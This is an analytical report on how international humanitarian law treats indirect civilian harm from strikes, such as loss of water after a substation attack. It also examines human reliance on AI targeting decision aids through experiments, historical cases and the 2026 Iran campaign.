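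The main reason for a narrow reading is uncertainty. Writing about unexploded munitions in 2002, Greenwood argued that only the risk during an attack and in the hours after it should count. The later risk depends on when civilians return, how much the authorities care about them, and who clears the ground, none of which the attacker can assess in advance. Pakistan and the United States supported this view. Kenneth Rizer, writing in a US Air Force journal in 2001, warned that once indirect effects count, nobody can say where to stop. It also seems unfair to count harm years later if an attacker may count only a fairly immediate advantage. The British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers suggested that the timescale does not matter as long as it is the same for advantage and harm.

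The text counts against the fairness argument, because the drafters restricted the advantage but not the harm. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, but it supports a test of foreseeability better than a deadline. Robinson and Nohle observe that some effects, such as environmental damage, are foreseeable years ahead, while others occur within days and nobody foresees them. New Zealand made the related point that unexploded munitions may pose the least danger in the hours after an attack, because the residents have fled and the danger begins when they return.

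### The substation after an hour, a week and six months

An hour after a daytime strike on the transformers, the pumps are still running on emergency fuel, and the only civilian harm is from blast and fragments in the apartment block across the street. Everyone agrees that a commander must weigh this harm.

By the end of the week, the district has had no piped water for about five days. The hospital cannot clean its wards properly, and families are drinking from shallow wells. On the broader view, all the resulting illness and death counts, because each step was foreseeable. The hospital deaths are much like the American manual's own example, except that they come from a loss of water rather than electricity. Diarrhoea among the residents is harder to classify, because a lawyer could call it either an early or a remote result of the attack, and the manual gives little guidance on which to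 choose.

The harm six months later depends on whether replacement transformers arrived, who controls the city and whether an epidemic started. An American commander could probably leave this harm out as remote. Gillard would include whatever was foreseeable, with less weight for the less likely parts. The attackers could not discount the harm much by planning to repair the substation after taking the city, because war is too unpredictable to rely much on such plans. Gillard gives even less weight to help from aid agencies, and finds it perverse to justify more harm by saying that humanitarians will deal with it.

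An invented example shows how much the number of expected deaths depends on the choice of reading. Suppose the blast is expected to kill four people. There is an 80% chance that the loss of water will kill ten more in the first week, and a 25% chance of a long outage that kills another 100 over six months. The table multiplies each number of deaths by its probability. These averages are only for comparing the readings.

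| Harm | All foreseeable harm | Only harm more likely than not | Only harm in the first hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blast | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss of water, first week | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Long outage, six months | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 12 | 4 |

Both sides could cite these figures. Two-thirds of the broadest total comes from its least certain entry, the long outage. If the chance of that outage were 10% instead of 25%, the total would fall from 37 to 22. But a commander who considers only the first hours would count four deaths in an attack that may well kill more than a hundred people. In *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law*, a paper on explosive weapons in cities, the ICRC warns that some attacks judged proportionate might not be if armed forces fully accounted for such indirect effects.

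The choice of reading probably matters even more for precautions than for proportionality. To judge proportionality, the commander has to weigh deaths against military advantage, and reasonable people may differ. To choose between two ways of attacking, the staff often need only compare the harm each would do. If the loss of water counts, the attackers have a strong legal reason not to bomb the transformers when they could feasibly silence the command post by cutting the single line to it. If later harm does not count, the two options may look equally good, or the transformers may look better because they are easier to hit. The attackers may also have other options. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO sometimes dropped carbon graphite filaments, which disrupt a power supply temporarily. Robinson and Nohle attribute this partly to a policy of reducing long-term harm to civilians.

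### When earlier attacks have weakened the water system

Now suppose the same city has been under bombardment for months. The district's treatment plant works at half capacity, the pumping station has lost its generator, and no spare parts are getting through. The attackers have the same bomb and the same target, but this time the pumps stop as soon as the power fails.

All the lawyers who accept that reverberating effects count would give this harm more weight than before. The ICRC reasons that a commander who knows, or should know, that essential services are already damaged can foresee that further damage will hurt civilians more. Robinson and Nohle give the example of a treatment plant running at 50% capacity. They add that if the attacks come close together, the attacker probably knows about the earlier damage. In a long war, even a commander without a report on the plant should expect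 years of missed maintenance.

The earlier damage also makes the harm come sooner. Families who would have lost their water on the third day now lose it within minutes, as does the hospital. Much of the harm that a supporter of the American wording might have called remote becomes immediate. The narrower reading therefore protects civilians more in a city close to collapse than in one with reserves left, where an attack may use up the last of those reserves without causing any harm that a commander must count.

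The causation test also limits what an attacker must count to the harm that this attack adds. If the damaged water plant was going to shut down within a week for lack of chlorine, at least some of the later illness would have happened anyway. This could tempt planners to treat a failing system as already lost. They would need good evidence, because even a small further cut may lead people living on half their normal supply to start drinking from the river.

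### The 2022 declaration

In November 2022, more than 80 states endorsed a political declaration in Dublin on explosive weapons in populated areas, after negotiations led by Ireland. They agreed to restrict the use of such weapons, or refrain from it "as appropriate", when it may be expected to harm civilians. When planning operations and carrying out attacks, their forces are to take account of direct and indirect effects that "can reasonably be foreseen". The states also agreed to assess damage where feasible, share data on civilian harm, and help victims.

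The declaration is not a treaty. It created no new legal duties, and no court or inspectorate enforces it. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it in Dublin, but Israel and Russia did not. A few more states had joined by the first review conference, in Oslo in April 2024.

The declaration's wording on indirect effects closely resembles the ICRC's test, which makes it useful evidence of what governments think their forces can do. It does not settle the legal dispute, because a state can promise to consider an effect in its planning without accepting that the effect counts in the proportionality rule. The United States seems to have done this. Eight months after the US endorsement, the Pentagon updated its manual but left its sentence on remote harms unchanged.

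### Whether better forecasts enlarge the duty

If foreseeability depends on available information, a tool that produces more information should make more harm foreseeable. Geairon argues that AI creates no new obligations but contributes to "redefining and raising the level of due diligence expected" under existing ones. Vague expectations leave planners a wide margin of judgement, but once they have an estimate for each district, it is harder for them to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

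The argument is sound within its limits, and it doesn't depend on AI, since a telephone line to the city's water engineer would have the same effect. Gillard also applies the duty to verify to proportionality, and the resulting list of what planners should try to find out includes the effect of damage on essential services, the health consequences of a power cut and the results of earlier attacks. If a force has a week to plan and can get these answers from its own software in ten minutes, it would struggle to explain why asking was not feasible.

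A commander need not consult a model that has never been tested against real outages, and an engineer who knows the local network may be a better source. The law requires a reasonable effort to find out an attack's indirect effects, by whatever means work. It also makes allowance for urgency, though perhaps less than commanders would like. Staff who have twenty minutes to decide whether to attack a substation cannot build a model of the grid, but they could have run one the month before and marked every substation that feeds a pumping station. Gillard recommends putting such information into standing orders and rules of engagement so that it reaches people making quick decisions.

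A force without the tool is generally expected to foresee less, because what a commander can reasonably foresee depends partly on the force's resources. An armed group with a paper map does not have to produce the forecast that an air force could, but it still has to ask local people and use public information. The ban on disproportionate attacks is the same for both, though the force with more resources must do more to find out whether an attack would break it.

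If better tools bring stricter duties, a force might choose not to buy them, or might get rid of the ones it has. A recent test is the US civilian harm programme, launched in 2022, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the Pentagon also cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

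Such cuts probably do not lower the standard by much. Gillard's test covers information that a force has "or can reasonably be expected to have", which for a rich military should include what it was collecting a year earlier. But the treaty does not oblige a state to buy or keep any particular system, and governments must divide their money among many needs. Courts are unlikely to clarify this soon. Gillard found in 2018 that very few had applied the proportionality rule, and those cases concerned individual crimes, not a state's choice of equipment.

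### When the forecast shows no harm

Suppose the software predicts that destroying the substation will not affect civilian water. The prediction is part of the information available to the commander, and relying on it may be reasonable. But it may be wrong because the data omit the cable to the pumps, the kind of gap that Geairon warns about.

Whether the forecast excuses the commander then depends on what else the staff knew or could easily have checked. If they had confirmed that the network data were recent and complete, and nothing contradicted the result, the attack may be a lawful mistake. If an aid agency had sent them the pumping station's coordinates and a note about its power supply, they could not disregard that information because the program's forecast differed. In the ICRC's strict wording, a commander "may never ignore reasonably available information". A commander who had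 been told that the tool did not cover water could not use the absence of predicted harm to the water supply as an excuse.

The commander's personal liability may differ from the state's. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive". An officer who honestly believed a faulty forecast might lack that knowledge, even if the state had failed to take feasible precautions because nobody checked the data.

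Once staff have seen a forecast of serious harm, it is hard for them to call that harm unforeseeable. This gives cautious staff a reason to run the model, but careless staff have a reason to skip it so that they never see such a forecast. Geairon calls for forces to document how they interpreted and weighed the software's output, so that others can review the decision later. For the substation, a useful record would include the date of the network data, whether the data included the pumps, and what the staff did when they found the pumps missing.

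## How people respond to a machine's advice

In the substation case, the software may forecast no harm to the water supply while an aid agency has noted that the pumps depend on the substation. Some officers would trust the software and others the agency. Psychologists have studied such choices for decades, often with pilots and doctors, but the few experiments with military personnel are recent. Their results are less alarming than much of the legal writing on decision aids, though none of the experiments reproduces the conditions in which a staff chooses targets during a war.

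### Over-reliance, rejection and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as approving a strike that cuts power to pumps because the software wrongly shows a second power line. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as not checking an apartment block for a clinic because the software has no record of one.

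Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice is correct or more reliable than the alternative. For example, an officer might dismiss a well-founded warning that a basement is occupied only because it came from a program.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, can affect people who neither accept nor reject the advice. Suppose the software estimates that a strike would kill 8 people, and a patrol then reports that families have filled the basement. An analyst who would have estimated 40 deaths from the patrol's report alone might raise the software's estimate only to 15. A study that only counts how often people accept or reject advice would miss this effect.

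People may also follow a machine's advice because they have been ordered to. If a commander tells staff to approve every target above a certain score, an officer may comply without trusting the score. Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting mistakes to decisions high in the organization, not to the operator's bias. Training the operator would do little to prevent these mistakes while the order remained in force.

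In practice, orders and habits are hard to separate. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant, also describes a mix of human and machine failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis combat system and concludes that doctrine, training and procedures can themselves introduce automation bias.

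Researchers have suggested that people defer to machines because accepting a ready answer saves mental effort, and because sharing a decision with a machine can spare them some of the guilt if it goes badly. But high stakes can make people reluctant to rely on software. Experiments can test which tendency prevails in targeting.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course had emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for taking part. The researchers compared the volunteers with 702 members of the public who were aged 25 or younger, had some university education and had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

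Every participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five timed rounds were easier, and in the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

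After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training;
- whether the recommendation was right.

In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

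For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check those recommendations against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%). They responded similarly whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Members of the public changed theirs about as often for well-tested advisers (11.7%) as for those in training (11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that cadets have better calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on advice about as much as its reliability justifies.

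The cadets reasonably responded to the description of one adviser as well tested, but that adviser was no more accurate than the other because the researchers assigned right and wrong recommendations at random. Both were right about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, and participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment therefore shows how they reacted to a description of reliability, but not whether they could recognize a reliable aid by working with it.

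### Why 3.9% becomes 8.3%

The paper also gives adjusted rates of following wrong AI advice, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The earlier figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. They are about twice as high because leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly halves the denominator, as the table shows.

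| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. These adjustments seem to have changed little, since the last two rates in each column are close.

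The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. If half the advice was right, cadets received about 258 correct recommendations, and the researchers counted 229 rejections, almost nine in ten. But cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these trials they probably agreed with the advice from the start. The count of rejections appears to include those trials. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 44–45% is therefore not a rate of algorithm aversion in the usual sense, and it cannot show that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

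The figures for wrong advice have a similar problem, because participants who were already wrong could not be misled by a recommendation that agreed with them. The public scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had fewer correct answers to abandon than the cadets did. If both groups did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly one in ten of the cadets' correct first answers and one in three of the public's. This rough estimate suggests that the published rates understate the gap between the two groups.

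Part of the gap between the groups may reflect skill instead of attitudes to machines, since people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' performance. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were warier of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. But in the statistical model, neither background in AI nor trust in AI had a significant effect on who followed wrong advice. West Point also selects its students, and people were not randomly assigned to military training. The experiment is good evidence that these cadets made fewer such errors,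 but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### From aircraft to buildings

The cadets were about 22 and years away from commanding a targeting staff. Experienced officers might be better at spotting a bad recommendation, or they might be more used to trusting their staff's systems.

The task also had a clear answer that participants could check in seconds. An analyst has no guide for checking whether families are sheltering in a basement, or whether a man who phones fighters is one of them. Many decisions in cities are closer to the harder rounds, which the researchers left out of this comparison because participants could not always verify the advice. The experiment also required everyone to form a judgement before seeing the recommendation, whereas a decision aid often presents its proposed target first.

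The researchers could not test for errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Military staff may be especially prone to this error in a city, where they can take the lack of a software warning about a buried cable or a displaced family as reassurance.

The surveys were also three years apart, with the public answering in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people are still beginners with AI. Their reply is less convincing for university-educated people under 26 than for the public as a whole.

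### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be suspicious of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

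Researchers scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience of using AI. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% towards the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. If individuals change in the same way as they learn, a short introductory course could make users more confident in a decision aid before they can recognize its faults.

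The study compared different people at one time, so it does not show that individuals follow this path. It also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so some of the fall to 16% could come from experts rejecting good advice. Few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

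Participants relied most on a human analyst with extensive testing and training. But when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced analyst. A soldier's reaction to software may therefore depend on who would otherwise give the advice.

### When the machine is usually right

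A more accurate aid can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

A more accurate aid can still be the safer choice for forces, even if its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one aid makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its wary users catch 80, so 20 get through. If another makes only ten mistakes in 1,000, but its users have grown complacent and catch two, eight get through.

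The danger comes when conditions change. Suppose the force moves to an unfamiliar city, where both aids make 300 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. If users keep their old habits, the wary ones miss 60 of those mistakes and the complacent ones miss 240. Maven's image detectors similarly lost accuracy when the military took them from the desert to the Philippines. An aid's good record in one place may therefore leave staff poorly prepared for the next, unless someone tells them the record no longer applies.

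### Soldiers who trusted people more

Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human analysts in an experiment much closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a military targeting decision aid for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*.

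Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision aid, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

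The result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will treat a computer's recommendation as more authoritative than a colleague's, but it does not show that they check the computer's recommendations well enough. If only half the strikes proposed by either software or people deserve approval, an officer who approves 70% of the software's proposals and 80% of the people's prefers human advice but still relies too much on the software. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong, as they did at West Point.

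Experiments also lack much of the pressure of war, including the pressure to get through a long list of targets, so their results cannot rule out that people relied too heavily on a machine's advice in a particular campaign, as reported in the inquiry into the strike at Minab, Iran.

Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore a decision aid altogether in experiments held in August and September 2024. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiments. The 81 trainees each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or passed friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image recognition software, and some labels were wrong.

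Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The trainees made mistakes that correct labels might have prevented. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. They seem to have relied on their own judgement of the footage, which may be harder for a targeting analyst who sees only a score or a written summary. The researchers had also warned them that the labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

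In an October 2023 survey at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, senior American officers expressed more trust in AI that served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and had international oversight (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The survey described imaginary systems for strategic decisions and varied several features at once. It measured stated attitudes, so it does not show how the same officers would respond to a real recommendation with a few minutes to decide.

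Aversion does the most harm when the machine's advice is better than the user's own judgement. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a US Air Force experiment in which AI tools outperformed human planners. Because the real networks are classified, both used unclassified substitutes, so the planners had to work without the systems and data they knew. The result suggests that rejecting software can make planning worse, but how much worse in normal operations is unknown. Lushenko also cites research in which human–machine teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

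### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard (TIME, *Blaming Men Not Machines*). According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this identification. The case is a well-known example of people overriding a correct system, but the official record supports only part of that description.

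The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate sensor data. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to make that judgement themselves, and they got it wrong while fighting Iranian gunboats.

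Soon after the airliner took off, a Navy crew member detected a radio identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the plane was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The equipment may have picked it up from another aircraft, because an operator had to move its range setting by hand to follow the target.

Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

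The investigation could not explain the false reports of a descent. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up over the computer's track numbers for aircraft. The airliner had been track 4474, but the computer had changed its number to 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When the captain asked about track 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a study that uses the investigation's data, treats this confusion as one possible explanation. If it is right, the captain was acting on accurate information about the wrong aircraft rather than rejecting what the computer reported.

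The captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, had the opposite problem. He concluded from his own radar that the plane was civilian, but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its crew had a better picture from Aegis. His silence is closer to automation bias than to algorithm aversion, although the machine he trusted was on another ship.

Crowe doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome. The aircraft had come from an airfield that the military also used, was heading towards the ship and had not answered its warnings. He still recommended changing the displays to make vital information easier to pick out, and said the Navy should look at showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. During the attack, officers had to look back and forth between displays, and listening to a spoken report was quicker than checking them.

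### What improves calibration

An intervention improves calibration if it leads people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, or to accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. Several of the available results show only a change in how much people trust the machine, which is easier to achieve.

Evidence that training helps people judge a machine's advice is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and people with the strongest AI backgrounds in the nine-country study changed their answers least. However, neither study tested training by giving it to some participants and not others. CSET concludes that organizational efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, but that accidents remain possible. Training against automation bias may also fail to reduce aversion to machine advice, and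 Kahn and colleagues recommend studying the two separately.

Telling users how thoroughly an aid was tested can affect how much they rely on it, as the cadets' answers showed. This information helps only if it is true and applies to the task at hand.

General warnings may lead users to disregard correct advice as well as wrong advice. The Australian trainees were warned that labels could be wrong, and they made no measurable use of the correct ones either. Since every participant received the warning, the experiment cannot show whether the warning caused this. A more useful warning might describe when the software tends to fail, for example in snow or on images of damaged vehicles, so that users know which recommendations to check.

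Explanations can improve or impair how people judge a machine's advice. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion to the advice and, according to the researchers, led people to evaluate it more thoughtfully. Romeo and Conti warn in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A list of reasons may persuade an analyst that a score is sound even if all the reasons come from the same faulty phone record.

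The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. For the substation, a useful display would show the network data behind the forecast and the date of those data, next to the aid agency's note about the pumps. An officer could then see that the software had no record of the pumps' power line and call the water engineer before approving the strike.

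## How speed and volume change the choice of targets and strategy

Even a skilled officer can judge only the options that a decision aid shows. The aid may influence the attack through which options it includes and how it ranks them, even if its figures for each option are correct. A fast aid also changes how many targets a staff must judge in a day, and may change how commanders measure success.

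### Accurate options in a chosen order

Behavioural economists use the term "choice architecture" for the way the presentation of options influences what people choose. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level may sell more of it without taking anything off the menu. Woodcock (2026) applies the idea to decision aids in *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, a doctoral thesis on the law of targeting. Commanders may keep the capacity to decide, but according to the abstract, the software may still "enable and constrain the choice architectures" in which they do so. Woodcock discusses how an aid frames information, how its speed and opacity make a decision seem seamless, and how it brings out its users' biases.

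The substation case shows how this could work without any errors. Suppose the command post's generator has run out of fuel, and the software correctly gives these invented figures:

| Option | Ready in | Chance of silencing the command post | Expected deaths from the blast | People who lose their water |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bomb the transformers | 15 minutes | 90% | 4 | 80,000 |
| Attack the command post | 40 minutes | 80% | 12 | 0 |
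| Cut the single line | 3 hours | 60% | 1 | 0 |

The transformers rank first for speed and for chance of success, but the single line ranks first for fewest deaths from the blast. A display that shows only the two fastest options leaves out the line, and one without the last column hides the main reason to prefer it. Jamming the command post's radios won't appear unless someone has entered it as an option.

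War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, which concerns options that people can see. Experiments like the one at West Point cannot detect the trap, because participants cannot reject an option they are never shown. The article attributes the problem more to institutions than to software. If a headquarters rewards volume and speed, its staff will treat deliberation as a delay even if the software improves.

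Human staffs also discard options before a briefing, so commanders have never seen every option. But a commander can ask a planner what the staff left out and why, while a ranked list may come with no record of the excluded options. How much this matters in practice is an open question. A good way to test this would be to give several staffs the same target with different but accurate lists of options and compare their decisions.

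### From faster targeting to counting strikes

When people had to find and document every target themselves, their working hours limited how many targets they could list. *Designing for Reasonableness*, a study of decision aids and the law of targeting, describes systems, including one Israel uses, that produce targets faster than people ever did and faster than forces can strike them.

The first result of preparing targets faster is a longer target list. Analysts who can prepare ten targets a week have good reason to choose the ten whose loss would hurt the enemy most. If they can prepare a thousand, they can add minor depots and lookout posts. Striking these will probably contribute less to the war, but a strike on a minor depot endangers a family living beside it as much as a strike on a major depot would.

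When a decision aid recommends more targets, reviewers have less time for each one unless the force adds reviewers. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock argues that commanders need time to hesitate when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that the speed of AI can take that time away.

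Volume can also change how a force judges its own progress. The number of targets struck is an attractive measure because it is available every evening, whereas it may take months to learn whether attacks have weakened an enemy, and analysts may disagree about the answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar attraction in digital models of war, which let armed forces cut waste, reduce friction and speed up operations much as companies do in a competitive market. If headquarters judges a staff by its daily total of strikes, the staff has a reason to ask for more targets, even if earlier strikes achieved little.

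None of these steps is inevitable. The software makes a long list of targets easy to produce, but people decide whether to attack everything on it. A commander can keep the list short, add reviewers or refuse to report strike totals as progress.

### Dividing the reviewers' time

A simple formula gives the average time available for each review:

minutes per review = (number of reviewers × minutes each one works) / (number of targets × reviews per target)

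Suppose 12 reviewers each spend ten hours a day checking targets, which gives them 7,200 minutes in all, and each target gets one review.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Reviewers needed for three hours per target |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 180 | 12 |
| 400 | 18 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 300 |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist must each check every target, 1,000 targets a day leave 2.4 minutes for each check. Such short checks help to explain why witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

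Dividing a day's staff time by that day's strikes can understate the time spent on each target, because forces vet many targets before a war begins. Suppose 12 people work a total of 7,200 minutes on the first day, when the force strikes 1,000 targets. The division gives 7.2 minutes per target. But if 900 of those targets come from files that the same people prepared over the previous 100 days, working the same hours, each of those files received an average of 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. The other 100 targets share the first day's 7,200 minutes and get 72 minutes each.

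Files prepared that early may also be out of date. If it takes 15 minutes to check that a file is still correct, checking all 900 takes 13,500 minutes, almost twice the time the staff have in a day. They would have to start earlier, bring in more people or leave some files unchecked. According to news reports, outdated intelligence contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war.

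Targets also differ in how much review they need, which an average does not show. A staff may approve thirty aimpoints on one airfield after a single discussion, while one flat in a crowded street may take them all day. A count of targets is therefore weak evidence of the care taken over each decision unless it comes with the number of reviewers, the dates of the files and the kinds of target.

Attacking more targets also means more mistakes, even if reviewers are just as careful. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, a force that attacks 40 a day makes two mistakes in five days, while one that attacks 1,000 a day makes 50. Larry Lewis, the civilian harm researcher who called for checks on casualty estimates, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI only copies the way militaries already work, Lewis said, "it can speed up that type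 of error".

### 13,000 targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. These figures imply that the average fell to 400 to 450 targets a day after the first day. A force that chooses when to start a war can prepare its first target list in advance, so the first day's total probably reflects months of planning as well as fast software.

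In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war continued, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and some of the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

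Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said that forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes will bring strategic success. He argued that the focus on how many targets US forces hit had damaged their chances of a meaningful victory.

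The course of the war supports part of this argument. Striking thirteen thousand targets in a month did not produce the victory that the Trump administration repeatedly declared. But the outcome alone cannot show what leaders believed when they ordered the strikes, or whether they would have planned a different campaign with slower tools.

An older explanation is that bombing alone rarely achieves a war's political aims. O'Connor compares Cooper's report with remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) describes Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI. If this explanation is right, faster targeting may simply bring a force to the end of its target list sooner. Feldstein's more cautious claim, that AI could worsen an existing flaw in American doctrine,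 is compatible with it. A staff that always has another target ready can attack for longer before anyone has to ask what the attacks are achieving.

### Using speed for restraint

The same speed can also help a commander hold back. Suppose an enemy officer is in a crowded building. A force that needs two hours to prepare an attack may have to commit to it while the officer is still there. If the force can attack within five minutes, it can wait until the officer is driving along an empty road. With fast information, a crew can also learn that a family has entered a building while there is still time to call off the attack.

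Better information can save weapons too. If a two-hour-old image shows only that a missile launcher is in one of four sheds, planners may decide to bomb all four. A live image showing which shed the launcher entered would let them use one bomb and spare the people living near the other three.

Speed can also free people to do other work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this benefit but qualifies it with "in a perfect world". Suppose software cuts the review of each target from three hours to one without making it less thorough. If the 12 reviewers kept their list at 40 targets a day, they would gain 80 hours for watching entrances, calling engineers and looking for evidence that a target is wrong. They would gain no time if they reviewed 120 targets a day instead.

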